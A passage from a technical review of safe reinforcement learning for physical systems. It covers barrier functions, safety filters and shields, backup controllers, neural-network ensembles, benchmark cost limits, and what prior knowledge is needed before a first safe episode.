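When h reaches −ε/α, the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays in a slightly larger set, where h ≥ −ε/α. For the cart, with ε = 0.1 metres per second and α = 1, the margin can fall to −0.1 metres. If the barrier function treats the wall as 0.1 metres closer than it is, the weaker guarantee still prevents a collision.

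Control researchers call this kind of analysis *projection-to-state safety*. It projects the error in the full model onto dh/dt and ignores the rest. For example, if a barrier function depends only on a Segway's tilt, the analysis includes errors in the predicted tilt but not in the predicted position along the floor.

The result depends on two conditions. First, ε must cover the largest error near the edge of the set, including places the training episodes missed, so a small average error on the recorded data is not enough. Second, the machine must have some strength in reserve. When h is negative, the cart's filter requires braking of more than 2 m/s², which the cart cannot deliver. Engineers can provide a reserve by designing the filter for weaker brakes than the cart has, for example with h = d − v²/3.

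### Filters that allow for uncertainty

A filter can also add a safety margin for what the model does not yet know. In *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022) use a version for separate time steps, in which h may lose at most a share η of its value per step:

h(predicted next state) − margin ≥ (1 − η) h(current state)

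The margin covers random disturbances. It is large enough that, with a chosen probability, no disturbance during the episode exceeds it.

Each episode begins from the same state. The algorithm draws one model at random from those that fit the data and plans as if this model were true, while the filter corrects each planned action. Because the drawn models differ, the system tries different routes. In one simulation, a robot had to cross an area with an unknown wind. After ten episodes, it had found a strip where the wind helped, and its reward was −118.6, close to the −117.6 of a planner given the true wind. A version that always planned with the best current estimate never found the strip, and its reward was −152.0.

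With high probability, h never falls below about −Lε/η, where ε is the prediction error after the initial data and L limits how quickly h changes between states. This bound has the same form as the −ε/α above. Further episodes bring the average cost closer to the best possible, but they don't change the theorem's safety bound, which depends on the initial data. Luo and colleagues assume that these data make the model reasonably accurate for every state and action. One method they describe is to take measurements at states and actions chosen to represent the whole space. On a real machine, that could mean visiting dangerous states before the safe method begins.

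Another test used a pendulum whose mass and length the model overestimated by 80%. A filter that used the uncorrected model let the pendulum exceed its angle limits. The learned filter kept the pendulum within them as training progressed, in tests from the starting state used in training and from a set of four starting states. Four starting states are too few to show which others it would work from.

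Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, base the safety margin on the filter's past prediction errors. At each step, the filter compares the predicted value of the safety condition with the actual value. The margin is set to cover most past errors, for example 95% of them. Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble old ones, but each change to the controller brings new states. The adaptive version therefore widens the margin after errors that exceed it and narrows it slightly after errors that don't. The method works with any model of the dynamics and does not assume that disturbances are normally distributed.

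The guarantee applies to each step, not to a whole episode. With a 5% limit and 300 steps, the theorem alone would allow the condition to fail up to 15 times per episode on average. A failure does not necessarily mean a collision, since h may still be positive.

In the simulations, the method did much better than that. Zhou and colleagues did ten learning runs of 50 episodes for each type of model, and the lowest value of h during training was always positive. One task was to stay outside a disc with a radius of 0.6. With their fastest accurate model, the lowest h was about 0.009, which puts the robot less than 0.01 outside the disc. Without the conformal margin, the robot hit the obstacle. The method still needs a safe set of initial data, and they did not test it on a real robot.

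### When no action passes the check

A margin for uncertainty can rule out every action. If the data do not rule out the possibility that the cart's brake pedal has no effect, no pedal command passes a worst-case check, however hard the pedal is pressed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can also have no solution when the system starts at the edge of the safe set and can no longer avoid leaving it.

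Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, prevent this by measuring the effect of a safe action before the machine needs that action. In their example, one car follows another. Even when the car ahead is far away, the algorithm checks the uncertainty in its estimate of the effect of braking. If the uncertainty reaches a critical level, the car brakes briefly to measure the effect. When it later comes close to the other car, the estimate for at least one type of action is certain enough for that action to pass the filter.

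The car provably stays in the safe set with high probability, even in regions without earlier data. This guarantee requires a rough model of the car and a barrier function that is valid for the real car. The training episodes have to cover the actions that a filter may need, such as braking, as well as many different states.

### Overriding the learner at the edge

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, leave the learner alone until the last moment. They treat safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the machine within its limits and a disturbance tries to push it out. Solving the game gives a number V for each state, which is the smallest distance from the limits that the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. The override follows a simple rule:

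- If V > 0, carry out the learner's action.
- Otherwise, carry out the action that raises V fastest in the worst case.

The nearest allowed action would be enough in theory. Fisac and colleagues prefer the strongest correction because the model may be wrong.

They tested the rule on a real quadrotor that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. The learned controller began with all its parameters at zero, so the quadrotor fell freely. At the edge of the safe set, the override applied full thrust, and the quadrotor hovered just above the floor. For a while it moved back and forth across the edge of the set. After about 40 seconds, it climbed under the learned controller, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the planned path. The quadrotor never crashed. Razin and colleagues' simulated quadcopter, which also sank early in training, had no such protection.

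The overrides slowed learning because the algorithm learns from the results of its own actions, and the data recorded during an override show the results of the filter's actions instead. The algorithm also gets no practice recovering from unsafe states, since the overrides keep it from reaching them.

In this test, the model allowed for an unknown vertical acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. A second test replaced this fixed range with one estimated by a Gaussian process. After 10 seconds of data, the new range was too narrow in places, so the resulting safe set was too large. The quadrotor avoided an accident because the program also compared each measured acceleration with the range. When the measurements showed that the model was locally unreliable, the program overrode the learner even though V was positive. After 20 seconds of data, the program calculated a better range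 and a smaller safe set, and it no longer had to override the learner for this reason.

In a third test, the researchers turned on a fan near the floor about 45 seconds into a flight. The model did not include the fan. The quadrotor hit the ground several times without this check, but with it, the quadrotor detected the unexpected force and stayed out of the area.

In theory, a partly wrong model can be enough to keep the machine safe. The states with the same value of V form a closed boundary around the states with higher values. If the model is right everywhere on one such boundary, the safe controller can keep the machine inside it, even if the model is wrong elsewhere. Calculating the probability that the model is right on a whole boundary was too slow, so the experiments checked only the current state, which gives a weaker guarantee. The quadrotor model also had only two state variables,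 height and vertical speed, and V becomes much harder to calculate with each additional variable.

### Checking that a backup controller can still recover

*Recovery-based shielding* avoids calculating V for every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and an invariant set in which that controller is known to be safe. At each step, the program predicts the result of carrying out the learner's action once and then following the backup controller for N steps. A Gaussian process gives a region of likely states for each step. If all these regions avoid the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the machine carries out the learner's action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

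Koller and colleagues search for a new return plan at every step, whereas this method checks only the backup controller's path. Checking only that path is faster, but the method may reject an action even when the system could recover from it using a better plan.

The risks of the individual checks add up, so an episode of 1,000 steps with a limit of 0.01% per step has a total risk of at most 10%. The theorem applies only to episodes that start inside the invariant set, and only once the Gaussian process gives reliable ranges. Early in training, the ranges were not yet reliable, and some violations occurred.

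The learned controller practices mostly inside the Gaussian-process model, in short simulated runs that start from states the real machine has visited. These runs do not use the shield, but mistakes in them do no damage because they are simulated. Goodall and Belardinelli also implemented a way to start runs more often from rarely visited states. The shield restricts which states the real machine visits, and therefore where simulated runs can start, but those runs can continue into states the machine has not visited.

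They compared the finished systems with CPO and with PPO-Lag, which adjusts a penalty on violations during training. These are averages over five runs for four of the ten tasks:

| Task | Shield: reward, safety | CPO: reward, safety | PPO-Lag: reward, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole moving at a target speed | 31, 100% | 152, 98% | 171, 81% |
| Mountain car with a wall | 91, 100% | −30, 99.5% | 73, 88% |
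| Second obstacle course | 23, 100% | 15, 94% | 34, 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 98% | 624, 0% |

The shielded system was safe in all ten tasks at the end of training, but on the moving cart-pole it earned only a fifth of CPO's reward. The comparison is uneven because CPO and PPO-Lag had no backup controller.

The perfect result for Hopper came entirely from the backup controller, because the shield overrode the learned controller at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for survival. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that the method depends on a good backup controller and a large enough invariant set, both of which are hard to find for complicated robots.

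### Barriers that depend on the starting states

The barrier functions so far describe a safe set and give the same guarantee from every starting state inside it. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) instead uses a barrier function that limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This function, B, is low in the initial states and high in the unsafe ones, and its expected value falls with each step.

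If B is never negative, a standard result in probability theory gives:

Pr[the system ever reaches an unsafe state] ≤ B(s₀) / (lowest value of B among the unsafe states)

If B is 0.05 at the starting state and at least 1 in every unsafe state, the risk of reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%. If the same controller starts where B is 0.4, the limit is 40%. A wider range of starting states can therefore weaken the guarantee even if the dynamics and the controller stay the same.

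The method does not require known dynamics. It learns B and the controller at the same time, and estimates from recorded transitions how B will change on average. If an action would break the condition on B, the algorithm replaces it with a safe one. According to Majumdar and colleagues, this did not reduce the reward in their experiments, and the guarantee improved with more exploration. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the first episodes, when the controller is least skilled.

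### Building the constraint into the controller

Engineers can also design a controller that is unable to choose a forbidden action. For the cart, let r be the braking that the barrier condition requires in the current state, or zero if it requires none. A neural network outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and the cart brakes at:

b = r + p(2 − r)

The braking is then always between r and 2 m/s². A cart that starts in the safe set stays there whatever the network's parameters are, so the set is *forward invariant* under every controller of this form. The learning algorithm can therefore begin with random parameters and change them freely. Perkins and Barto restricted actions on the same principle in 2002.

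At 5 metres and 4 m/s, the filter raises every proposal below 1.5 m/s² to 1.5, so small changes to such a proposal don't change the braking and the algorithm can't learn from them. With the formula, any change in p changes the braking, except on the edge of the set, where r is 2.

The formula depends on the model as much as the filter does. If the brakes are weaker than the model predicts, r is too small and the cart can crash under either design.

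### Taking the filter away

A controller trained with a filter that prevents every accident may not learn to avoid accidents itself. Suppose a cart is 5 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s. One controller proposes coasting, and another proposes braking at 1.5 m/s². With the filter on, the cart brakes at 1.5 m/s² in both cases and earns the same reward. If the controllers otherwise agree, training doesn't favour the one that brakes. Without the filter, the first controller may drive the cart into the wall.

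The learning algorithm can partly avoid this by subtracting reward whenever the filter intervenes. The first controller then scores worse than the second, but if the penalty is small, a fast approach that relies on the filter may still receive more reward than a careful one.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the effect directly by running the learned controller with and without its shield after each update. The shield prevented all violations. Without it, the controller was still unsafe at the end of training, even though it had practised unshielded in the learned model, where a run earned no more reward once it became unsafe. They see the result as a trade-off between reward and safety. On these tasks, the shield had to stay on to keep the controller safe.

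Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor also continued to trigger overrides after it learned to follow its path, but only during the steep descents. The learned controller might not have crashed there without them, because the override assumed a worse disturbance than the quadrotor probably faced.

Engineers can measure how much a finished controller depends on its filter without switching the filter off. If the filter changes no action during a run, the run is the same as it would have been without the filter. Suppose a fixed controller completes 299 independent test runs without a failure or an intervention by the filter. By the clean-record formula, we can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of runs without the filter, as long as the starting states come from the same distribution. On real hardware, this test is much safer than removing the filter.

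## Neural-network models and cautious prior policies

Many of the filters and planners described so far rely on a Gaussian process, and most of the tests involved systems with only a few state variables. With n measurements, computing the mean and variance requires solving equations with an n × n matrix. The computing time grows with n³, so doubling the data makes it eight times as long. One of the camera experiments below lasts five million time steps. A Gaussian process fitted to all the data from that run would need a matrix with 25 trillion entries, or about 200 terabytes of memory.

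Extra dimensions also spread the data more thinly. In two of the studies below, describing a small race car's recent motion and commands takes 45 numbers. Trying just two values of each number in every combination would take 2⁴⁵ measurements, or about 35 trillion. Camera images are harder still, because three greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels contain 12,288 values and a standard kernel compares images pixel by pixel. If a thin pole moves sideways by its own width, almost all of its pixels change, just as they would if it moved across the whole picture. The kernel therefore treats two nearly identical states as unrelated.

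### Disagreement between networks

Researchers often replace the Gaussian process with an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that all learn to predict the next state but start from different random parameters. Training pushes the networks towards the same predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions tend to differ elsewhere. The standard deviation of the predictions serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

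Suppose five networks predict the cart's braking strength. At 1 m/s, where the cart has braked often, they all predict values close to 2 m/s². At 4 m/s, they predict 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 m/s², so the uncertainty there is 0.2 m/s². In many versions, each network also predicts how much the outcome varies at random. For example, all five may predict that a gust can push a drone 10 centimetres off course. More data would not reduce this random variation, so only the differences between networks count as epistemic uncertainty.

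The exchange gives up the theorem that the intervals probably contain the true dynamics everywhere at once, as long as the dynamics are no more complex than the assumed limit B. No such theorem guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the range of five networks' predictions, since all five can make the same mistake. If they were trained only on data from the cart braking at up to 2 m/s, they may all predict a deceleration of 2 m/s² at 4 m/s too. Their predictions then barely differ, even if the real brakes fade to 1.5 m/s² at that speed.

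In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the neural-network version of their method as a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". The other work on ensembles described here has the same gap. Any safety theorems assume reliable uncertainty intervals, which a Gaussian process (GP) can provide, but the tests on complicated robots use neural networks.

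### ActSafe: explore first, then pursue the reward

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, present a method that ignores the task's reward at first. Engineers have to supply at least one controller whose expected cost is within the limit, along with a limit on the complexity of the dynamics. In the theory, every episode begins in the same state. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the controllers whose expected cost stays within the limit under every model that fits the data.
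2. Among these, run the one whose predicted path collects the most uncertainty, added up over all its steps.
3. Update the model with the new data, and repeat for a fixed number of episodes.
4. After that, run the controller with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the first check.

Without the exploration phase, the learner might never collect the data that would show the best controller to be safe.

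With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode uses a controller whose expected cost is within the limit. The theorem also gives a number of episodes n after which the controller's reward is within ε of the best that safe exploration can reach:

n ≥ K (m + 1) T⁶ γₙ βₙ⁴ / ε²

T is the number of steps per episode, m is the number of times the safe set has to expand, and K collects constants of the problem. γₙ measures how much the model could learn from n episodes, and βₙ is the multiplier for the model's intervals. Both grow with n, so doubling the length of an episode makes the bound at least 64 times as large. The theorem fixes the starting state, so it does not cover how the controller behaves from any other state.

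The first tests used Gaussian processes and two simulated systems, a pendulum and a cart-pole. The pendulum's angular speed had to stay below 6 radians per second, and the cart had to stay near the centre of its track. ActSafe stayed within these limits during ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average prediction broke them, as did OPAX, an exploration method without a safety constraint. When the researchers then used the learned models to swing the pole upright, ActSafe earned less reward than the other two methods.

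For camera images, the method uses an ensemble of neural networks, which makes it impractical to find the worst model that fits the data. The program instead increases each step's predicted cost by the networks' disagreement times a weight chosen by hand. It also needs data before its first safe episode, so As and colleagues let it collect 200,000 steps before applying the safety requirement.

The tests took place in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks released by OpenAI in 2019, where a robot must reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazards. ActSafe violated the cost limit much less than CPO and two methods that also learn a model from images, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag. Its reward was slightly below LAMBDA's. In harder versions of the tasks, where the robot received reward only near the goal, ActSafe received far more reward than a version of it that pursued reward from the start, and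 it exceeded the limit once, in one of three tasks.

Avoiding danger can speed up exploration. In a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned enough from a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, this is because OPAX also spent time in unsafe states, whereas ActSafe searched a smaller region that contained the reward.

### Checking a controller against a finite set of models

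Vignola and colleagues draw a fixed number of models at random and require the controller to be safe under each, rather than searching for the worst model. Their method, SBSRL, assumes a rough model of the dynamics, a bound on its error, and at least one controller that meets the cost limit with some margin for every model within that bound. Each episode begins in a state drawn from the initial-state distribution, and the cost limit applies to the average cost over those starts.

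Before the first episode, the program draws M possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process. After each episode, it moves any prediction that now lies outside the model's interval to the nearest edge of that interval. It then looks for the controller with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions. The expected cost must be below the limit by a small margin in all M versions, and the predicted path must include a minimum amount of uncertainty. Exploration ends when no safe controller meets the uncertainty requirement.

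For the safety theorem to hold, at least one of the M models has to be close to the real system. To make this likely, M must satisfy:

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−D(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

D is the number of state variables, ζ is the largest error allowed in the closest model, and φ(ζ) is a positive number that grows as ζ shrinks. With δ = 5%, B = 2 and four state variables, the formula requires at least 8,900 models even when φ(ζ) is set to zero. With seven state variables, it requires 3.6 million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large. They used 30 models in their Gaussian-process experiments and five networks in the others.

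The cost limit also has to be lowered to allow for the remaining error, by:

ζ √D T² C / σ

Here C is the highest possible cost of a step and σ is the standard deviation of the random disturbances. With 100 steps, four state variables, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 200,000 times ζ. For the limit to fall by no more than 1, the closest model has to match the real dynamics to within five millionths, which makes φ(ζ), and therefore M, even larger.

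If M is large enough, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Exploration ends after a number of episodes proportional to γ³/ε², where γ measures, as before, how much the model could learn from the data. The final controller is within ε of the best one the method could reach by gradual changes from a controller known at the start to be safe. As in the work of Prajapat and colleagues, the method cannot reach controllers that require an unsafe change.

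On the simulated pendulum and cart-pole, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good controller sooner than ActSafe, which began with three or five episodes of pure exploration. The main experiments drew a new model at every time step instead of keeping the same 30 throughout. This is faster, but the theorem does not cover it. In a separate comparison, the version the theorem does cover performed about as well and never exceeded the limit.

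Vignola and colleagues then tested the neural-network version on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind some tyres. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the cost limit allowed light contact with the tyres. A safe but slow controller first collected 25,000 measurements at 60 per second, or about seven minutes of driving. Over the next 75 episodes, repeated three times, SBSRL improved on that controller's reward and stayed within the cost limit. A version that used only the networks' average had higher costs.

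In five simulated tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout 25 runs per task. MBPO, a similar method without the safety margin, sometimes exceeded it. Five networks were enough to stay safe on the cart-pole. With more networks, the cost fell further below the limit and the reward dropped slightly, as expected when a controller has to satisfy more models at once.

### A cautious controller to fall back on

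Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a complete controller that is safe but performs poorly. It might come from a simulator or from old recordings. Their method, SOOPER, lets a new controller drive as long as the old one could still take over within the cost budget. At each step, the program adds up two numbers:

(cost so far in this episode) + (cautious forecast of the cost if the old controller takes over after this action)

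If the sum is below the budget, the system carries out the new controller's action. Otherwise, it carries out the old controller's. For example, with a budget of 25 and a cost of 10 so far, the new controller continues if the forecast is 12 but not if it is 16. (The actual formula gives later costs less weight.) The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty at every step, so the old controller takes over earlier where the model has little data.

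This is similar to the shield of Goodall and Belardinelli, but SOOPER limits a total cost instead of requiring a return to an invariant set. If an episode begins in a state where the forecast already exceeds the budget, the old controller takes over at once. The budget applies on average over the initial-state distribution, so a few such starts can have high total costs without breaking the constraint.

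The new controller practises inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the old controller would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the old controller would have earned from there. If the learner has already earned 10 and this estimate is 40, a takeover gives it a total of 50, so a safe route that earns 80 without a takeover is better. The reward also includes a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which encourages exploration and helps enlarge the set of controllers that pass the check.

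With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that, from every state, the old controller's expected cost is no higher than the best controller's. This is a strong assumption, because the new controller may take the system into states the old one was not designed to handle.

Wendl and colleagues also limit the *cumulative regret*, which is the total reward lost over N episodes compared with always using the best safe controller:

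regret ≤ constant × Γ^(7/2) × √N

Γ again measures how much the model can learn from the data. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode falls roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of episodes. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final controller, and the reward during exploration can be arbitrarily poor.

SOOPER's main test used five simulated tasks in which the old controllers had been trained with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. The comparison methods were SAILR, which also has a backup controller, and CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard algorithms that limit expected cost. They started from the same old controllers but did not always stay within the limit. SOOPER also stayed within the limit on a cart-pole observed only through camera images. In that test, it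 learned to predict a shorter description of each image, produced by a previously trained network, rather than the pixels themselves.

The old controller for the real race car came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward and stayed within the cost limit. The two controllers worked together in these tests, so the results do not show whether the new one would be safe alone.

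### Treating uncertainty as a crash

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, require neither a safe controller nor a rough model of the dynamics. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs a definition of failure and some initial recordings, which can come from any controller. It repeats this cycle:

1. Train an ensemble on all the data so far, and call a combination of state and action *certain* if the networks' uncertainty about the result is below a threshold.
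2. Train a safety filter inside the ensemble. The filter gains 1 point for each safe step and receives a large penalty if the system fails or leaves the certain region.
3. Train a controller with this filter switched on, both in the ensemble and on the real system, and subtract reward whenever the filter corrects it.
4. Add the new recordings to the data, and start again with a new filter and a new controller.

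New data enlarge the region where the model is certain, so the next filter can allow more actions. To make the filter easy to learn, Eisele and colleagues represent it as a single vector of length less than 1. The vector points towards safer actions, and its length determines how many actions the filter forbids. For a cart whose action runs from −1 (full acceleration) to 1 (full braking), a vector of length 0.25 towards braking allows all actions above −0.5, while one of length 0.9 allows only those above 0.8. Training favours short vectors, so the filter forbids no more actions than necessary.

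Eisele and colleagues train the filter in simulation from three groups of starting states: the usual initial-state distribution, states shortly before an earlier simulated run failed, and states from runs with high reward. The second group gives the filter practice where it still fails. König and colleagues similarly step back from a counterexample, but Eisele and colleagues estimate how far back to go. The third group is included because excessive caution in those states would reduce the controller's reward the most. When Eisele and colleagues trained the cart-pole filter from the usual starting states only, failures increased and reward fell slightly. Episodes on the real system begin in the usual states.

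Dyna-SAuR has no theorem on the number of episodes or real failures. Eisele and colleagues prove how a filter's learned score relates to the expected time to failure. If each future step counts 1% less than the one before it, the highest possible score is 100, and a score of 90 implies an expected time to failure of at least 298 steps. This result applies to the learned model and carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate throughout its certain region.

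Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures on both test tasks than each of three other methods: PPO-Lag, which limits expected cost; DH-RL, an earlier way to learn a filter; and Infoprop-Dyna, which has no safety mechanism. On the cart-pole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. Like Dyna-SAuR, Infoprop-Dyna received the initial recordings. PPO-Lag and DH-RL could not use recordings, so they first practised for the same number of steps, and their failures during that time did not count.

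The cart-pole's goal lay at the edge of what the machine could physically reach, far from all the initial recordings and outside the first certain region. By the end, the region had grown to include the goal, and the controller regularly operated in states absent from the initial recordings. For a walking robot with 17 state variables, the certain region also grew, but less, and the reward stopped improving after a good start. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method does not yet explore efficiently in systems with many dimensions.

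### Learning about danger by running into it

Algorithms that only limit expected cost, such as CPO, usually need no initial data or safe controller, but they have to enter unsafe states to discover them. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, tried to make such algorithms learn more from each accident.

After every episode, the program labels each state with the number of steps that followed before the system entered an unsafe state. A neural network learns to predict this number for any state by giving a probability for "one step", "two steps" and so on up to a limit. The controller receives these probabilities as extra input, so it can react to a state that resembles one from which an earlier controller soon failed. Training the network on data from many earlier controllers worked better than using data from only the current one, partly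 because the older data cover more states.

Mani and colleagues added the predictions to four algorithms that limit expected cost and ran each version five times. The tasks included a robot hand that must not drop a pen, a simulated car in traffic, and PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task with a cost limit of 10 per episode:

| Algorithm | Pen drops in training | Driving success | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 cost per 1,000 steps |
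|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 9% | 6.3 | 16.1 |
| CPO with predictions | 4,797 | 47% | 11.6 | 14.9 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 22% | 7.5 | 15.8 |
| CRPO with predictions | 4,626 | 53% | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 | 8% | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| TRPO-PID with predictions | 5,311 | 12% | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| SauteRL | 9,100 | 8% | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| SauteRL with predictions | 6,316 | 15% | 4.5 | 10.5 |

The predictions prevented about a fifth to a third of the pen drops, but the robot still dropped the pen more than 4,600 times in the best case. With the usual 1,000 steps per episode, every version also exceeded the PointGoal1 limit on average over training. These failures are acceptable in a simulator, but on a real machine, the methods that begin with a safe controller or recorded data are more practical, even though their networks come with no safety guarantees.

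Better predictions also made the controllers less overcautious. In a small grid world surrounded by water, a learner without safety information soon moved back and forth between two or three cells near its start and never reliably reached the goal, because early penalties had made every cell seem dangerous. A second learner, which received its distance from the water, explored a larger area and solved the task. However, the learned predictions can miss accidents that are many steps away. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The first cell of the track is not viable, but the network would classify it as safe.

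### What the benchmarks measure about starting states

In PointGoal1, the robot and its goal begin in random positions, so a controller can't succeed by memorising one route. Mani and colleagues varied the start, the goal and the water in their grid world for the same reason. But PointGoal1's test episodes come from the same distribution as its training episodes, so the benchmark measures whether a controller can cope with new examples of familiar starts. A good score doesn't show how it would cope with a start at high speed just in front of a hazard.

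Safety Gym's usual score is also an average, so a controller can score well even if it is always unsafe from a few starts. As and colleagues estimated each controller's cost from 50 episodes and set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, even a controller with no such starts can meet this limit while spending 2.5% of its steps in unsafe states. Over the 4,800 episodes after the warm-up, the limit allows 120,000 unsafe steps. Mani and colleagues set their limit at 10, so "safe" can mean different things in two studies of the same benchmark.

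The cart-pole task in the Real-World Reinforcement Learning suite, another common benchmark, is more lenient. It allows the cart to be outside its permitted range for up to 100 of every 1,000 steps, or a tenth of each episode. Counting each failure, as Eisele and colleagues did, shows more clearly what would happen to a real machine.

Researchers have used these benchmarks to test some changes in dynamics. As and colleagues altered the strength of a robot's motors and the friction of the floor after 300,000 training steps, and found that the method stayed safe only when it allowed for uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues also changed the dynamics between the simulator and the test. Neither experiment shows what happens when the starting states change but the dynamics stay the same.

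## What must be known before the first episode, and how guarantees fail

Dyna-SAuR can start without a safe controller or a rough model, but no theorem bounds its failures on the real system. Methods that guarantee safety from the first episode all assume some prior knowledge, and no algorithm could remove this requirement.

### Two carts that need opposite commands

Suppose the only control on a cart is a lever. In cart A, pushing the lever forward brakes at up to 2 m/s² and pulling it back accelerates at up to 2 m/s². In cart B, the lever is reversed. The learner doesn't know which cart it has, and the first episode starts with the cart 4 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 4 m/s. This state is viable for both carts, but only a full push stops cart A in time, and only a full pull stops cart B.

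Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the controller gives a full push with probability p, cart A crashes with probability at least 1 − p and cart B with probability at least p, so one of them crashes with probability at least one half. The same is true after a thousand episodes if their data fit both carts equally well. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) make the same point about tuning a controller by trial, where no algorithm can guarantee, without further assumptions, that it will try only safe settings.

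More distance from the wall gives the learner time to test the lever. From 5 metres, it can push the lever and watch the speed. If it has cart B, the push speeds the cart up, and after 0.12 seconds the cart can no longer stop in time. From 10 metres, the learner has 0.65 seconds. From a standstill far from the wall, it can test the lever repeatedly. Even then, it has to know beforehand that a short push can't send the cart into the wall, for example because no command accelerates the cart at more than 2 m/s².

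### What each kind of knowledge allows

Engineers usually supply one or more of four things:

| Knowledge in advance | Example for the cart | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe starting set | A short test from a standstill at 20 metres is safe | A first episode | Whether any other start is safe |
| Backup controller | Full braking from 3 m/s stops the cart within 3 metres | Tests that end where the backup controller can take over | How far beyond that region the cart can safely go |
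| Smoothness bound | Braking strength changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per 1 m/s of speed | Conclusions about states close to the data | States far from the data |
| Rough model | The brakes deliver between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s² | Cautious plans before any data arrive | Better controllers that the margins rule out |

According to Fiedler and colleagues, a safe starting set is the most common assumption in controller tuning. It is of little use alone, because without a smoothness bound or a model, the learner could repeat the same safe episode forever and still be unable to certify a slightly different one. A rough model can sometimes also supply the backup controller. For example, if the brakes deliver at least 1.5 m/s², full braking is a safe backup from 4 m/s with at least 5.33 metres to stop.

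### Enough evidence before an irreversible step

Even from a safe starting state, a learner may be unable to find out what it needs to know. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, studies whether a controller can collect enough evidence before it has to act on that evidence. The paper defines a *commitment* as the first action after which the system would have no safe way to continue if some other plausible model were true. The measurement from this action arrives too late to justify taking it.

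In one example, a machine is either healthy or worn. Each round, the controller sets the power u between 0 and 1 and earns u points. A worn machine uses u² units of a thermal reserve each round, while a healthy machine uses none. The reserve starts at 2 units and never refills, and the machine overheats if the reserve falls below zero. A sensor reads u on average if the machine is worn and 0 if it is healthy, with noise of standard deviation 1.

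Over 1,000 rounds, a healthy machine at full power earns 1,000 points. A controller that has to protect a worn machine can earn only about 45, by running at about 4.5% power throughout. To use more power, it needs evidence that the machine is healthy. If the probability of overheating a worn machine must be at most one in a million, the readings have to be roughly a million times as likely for a healthy machine as for a worn one, which is 13.8 units of evidence on a natural-logarithm scale. Each round at power u provides u²/2 units on average, so using the whole heat reserve provides only 1 unit. Running at lower power for longer doesn't help, because heat and evidence both depend on u².

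By Saligrama's theorem, any controller that meets the one-in-a-million limit exceeds the worn machine's reserve in fewer than 10% of its runs on a healthy machine, so it loses at least 860 of the 1,000 points on average. No algorithm can meet the limit and avoid this loss unless the machine or its sensors change. If the reserve refills by 0.1 units per round, safe operation provides enough evidence after about 260 rounds. A sensor that measures the reserve itself would also work. Once the controller has run long enough to use 1 unit of a worn machine's reserve, each further reading adds half a unit of evidence without using more of the reserve, so about 28 readings are enough.

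Incomplete evidence can also help. In another of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components was faulty, and the controller had 36 rounds to check them, one at a time. It narrowed the list to 3.6 suspects on average and never removed the faulty component in 100,000 trials. By protecting only the remaining suspects, it earned 0.39 points per round. A controller that protected all eight components earned 0.16, and one that knew which component was faulty earned 1.

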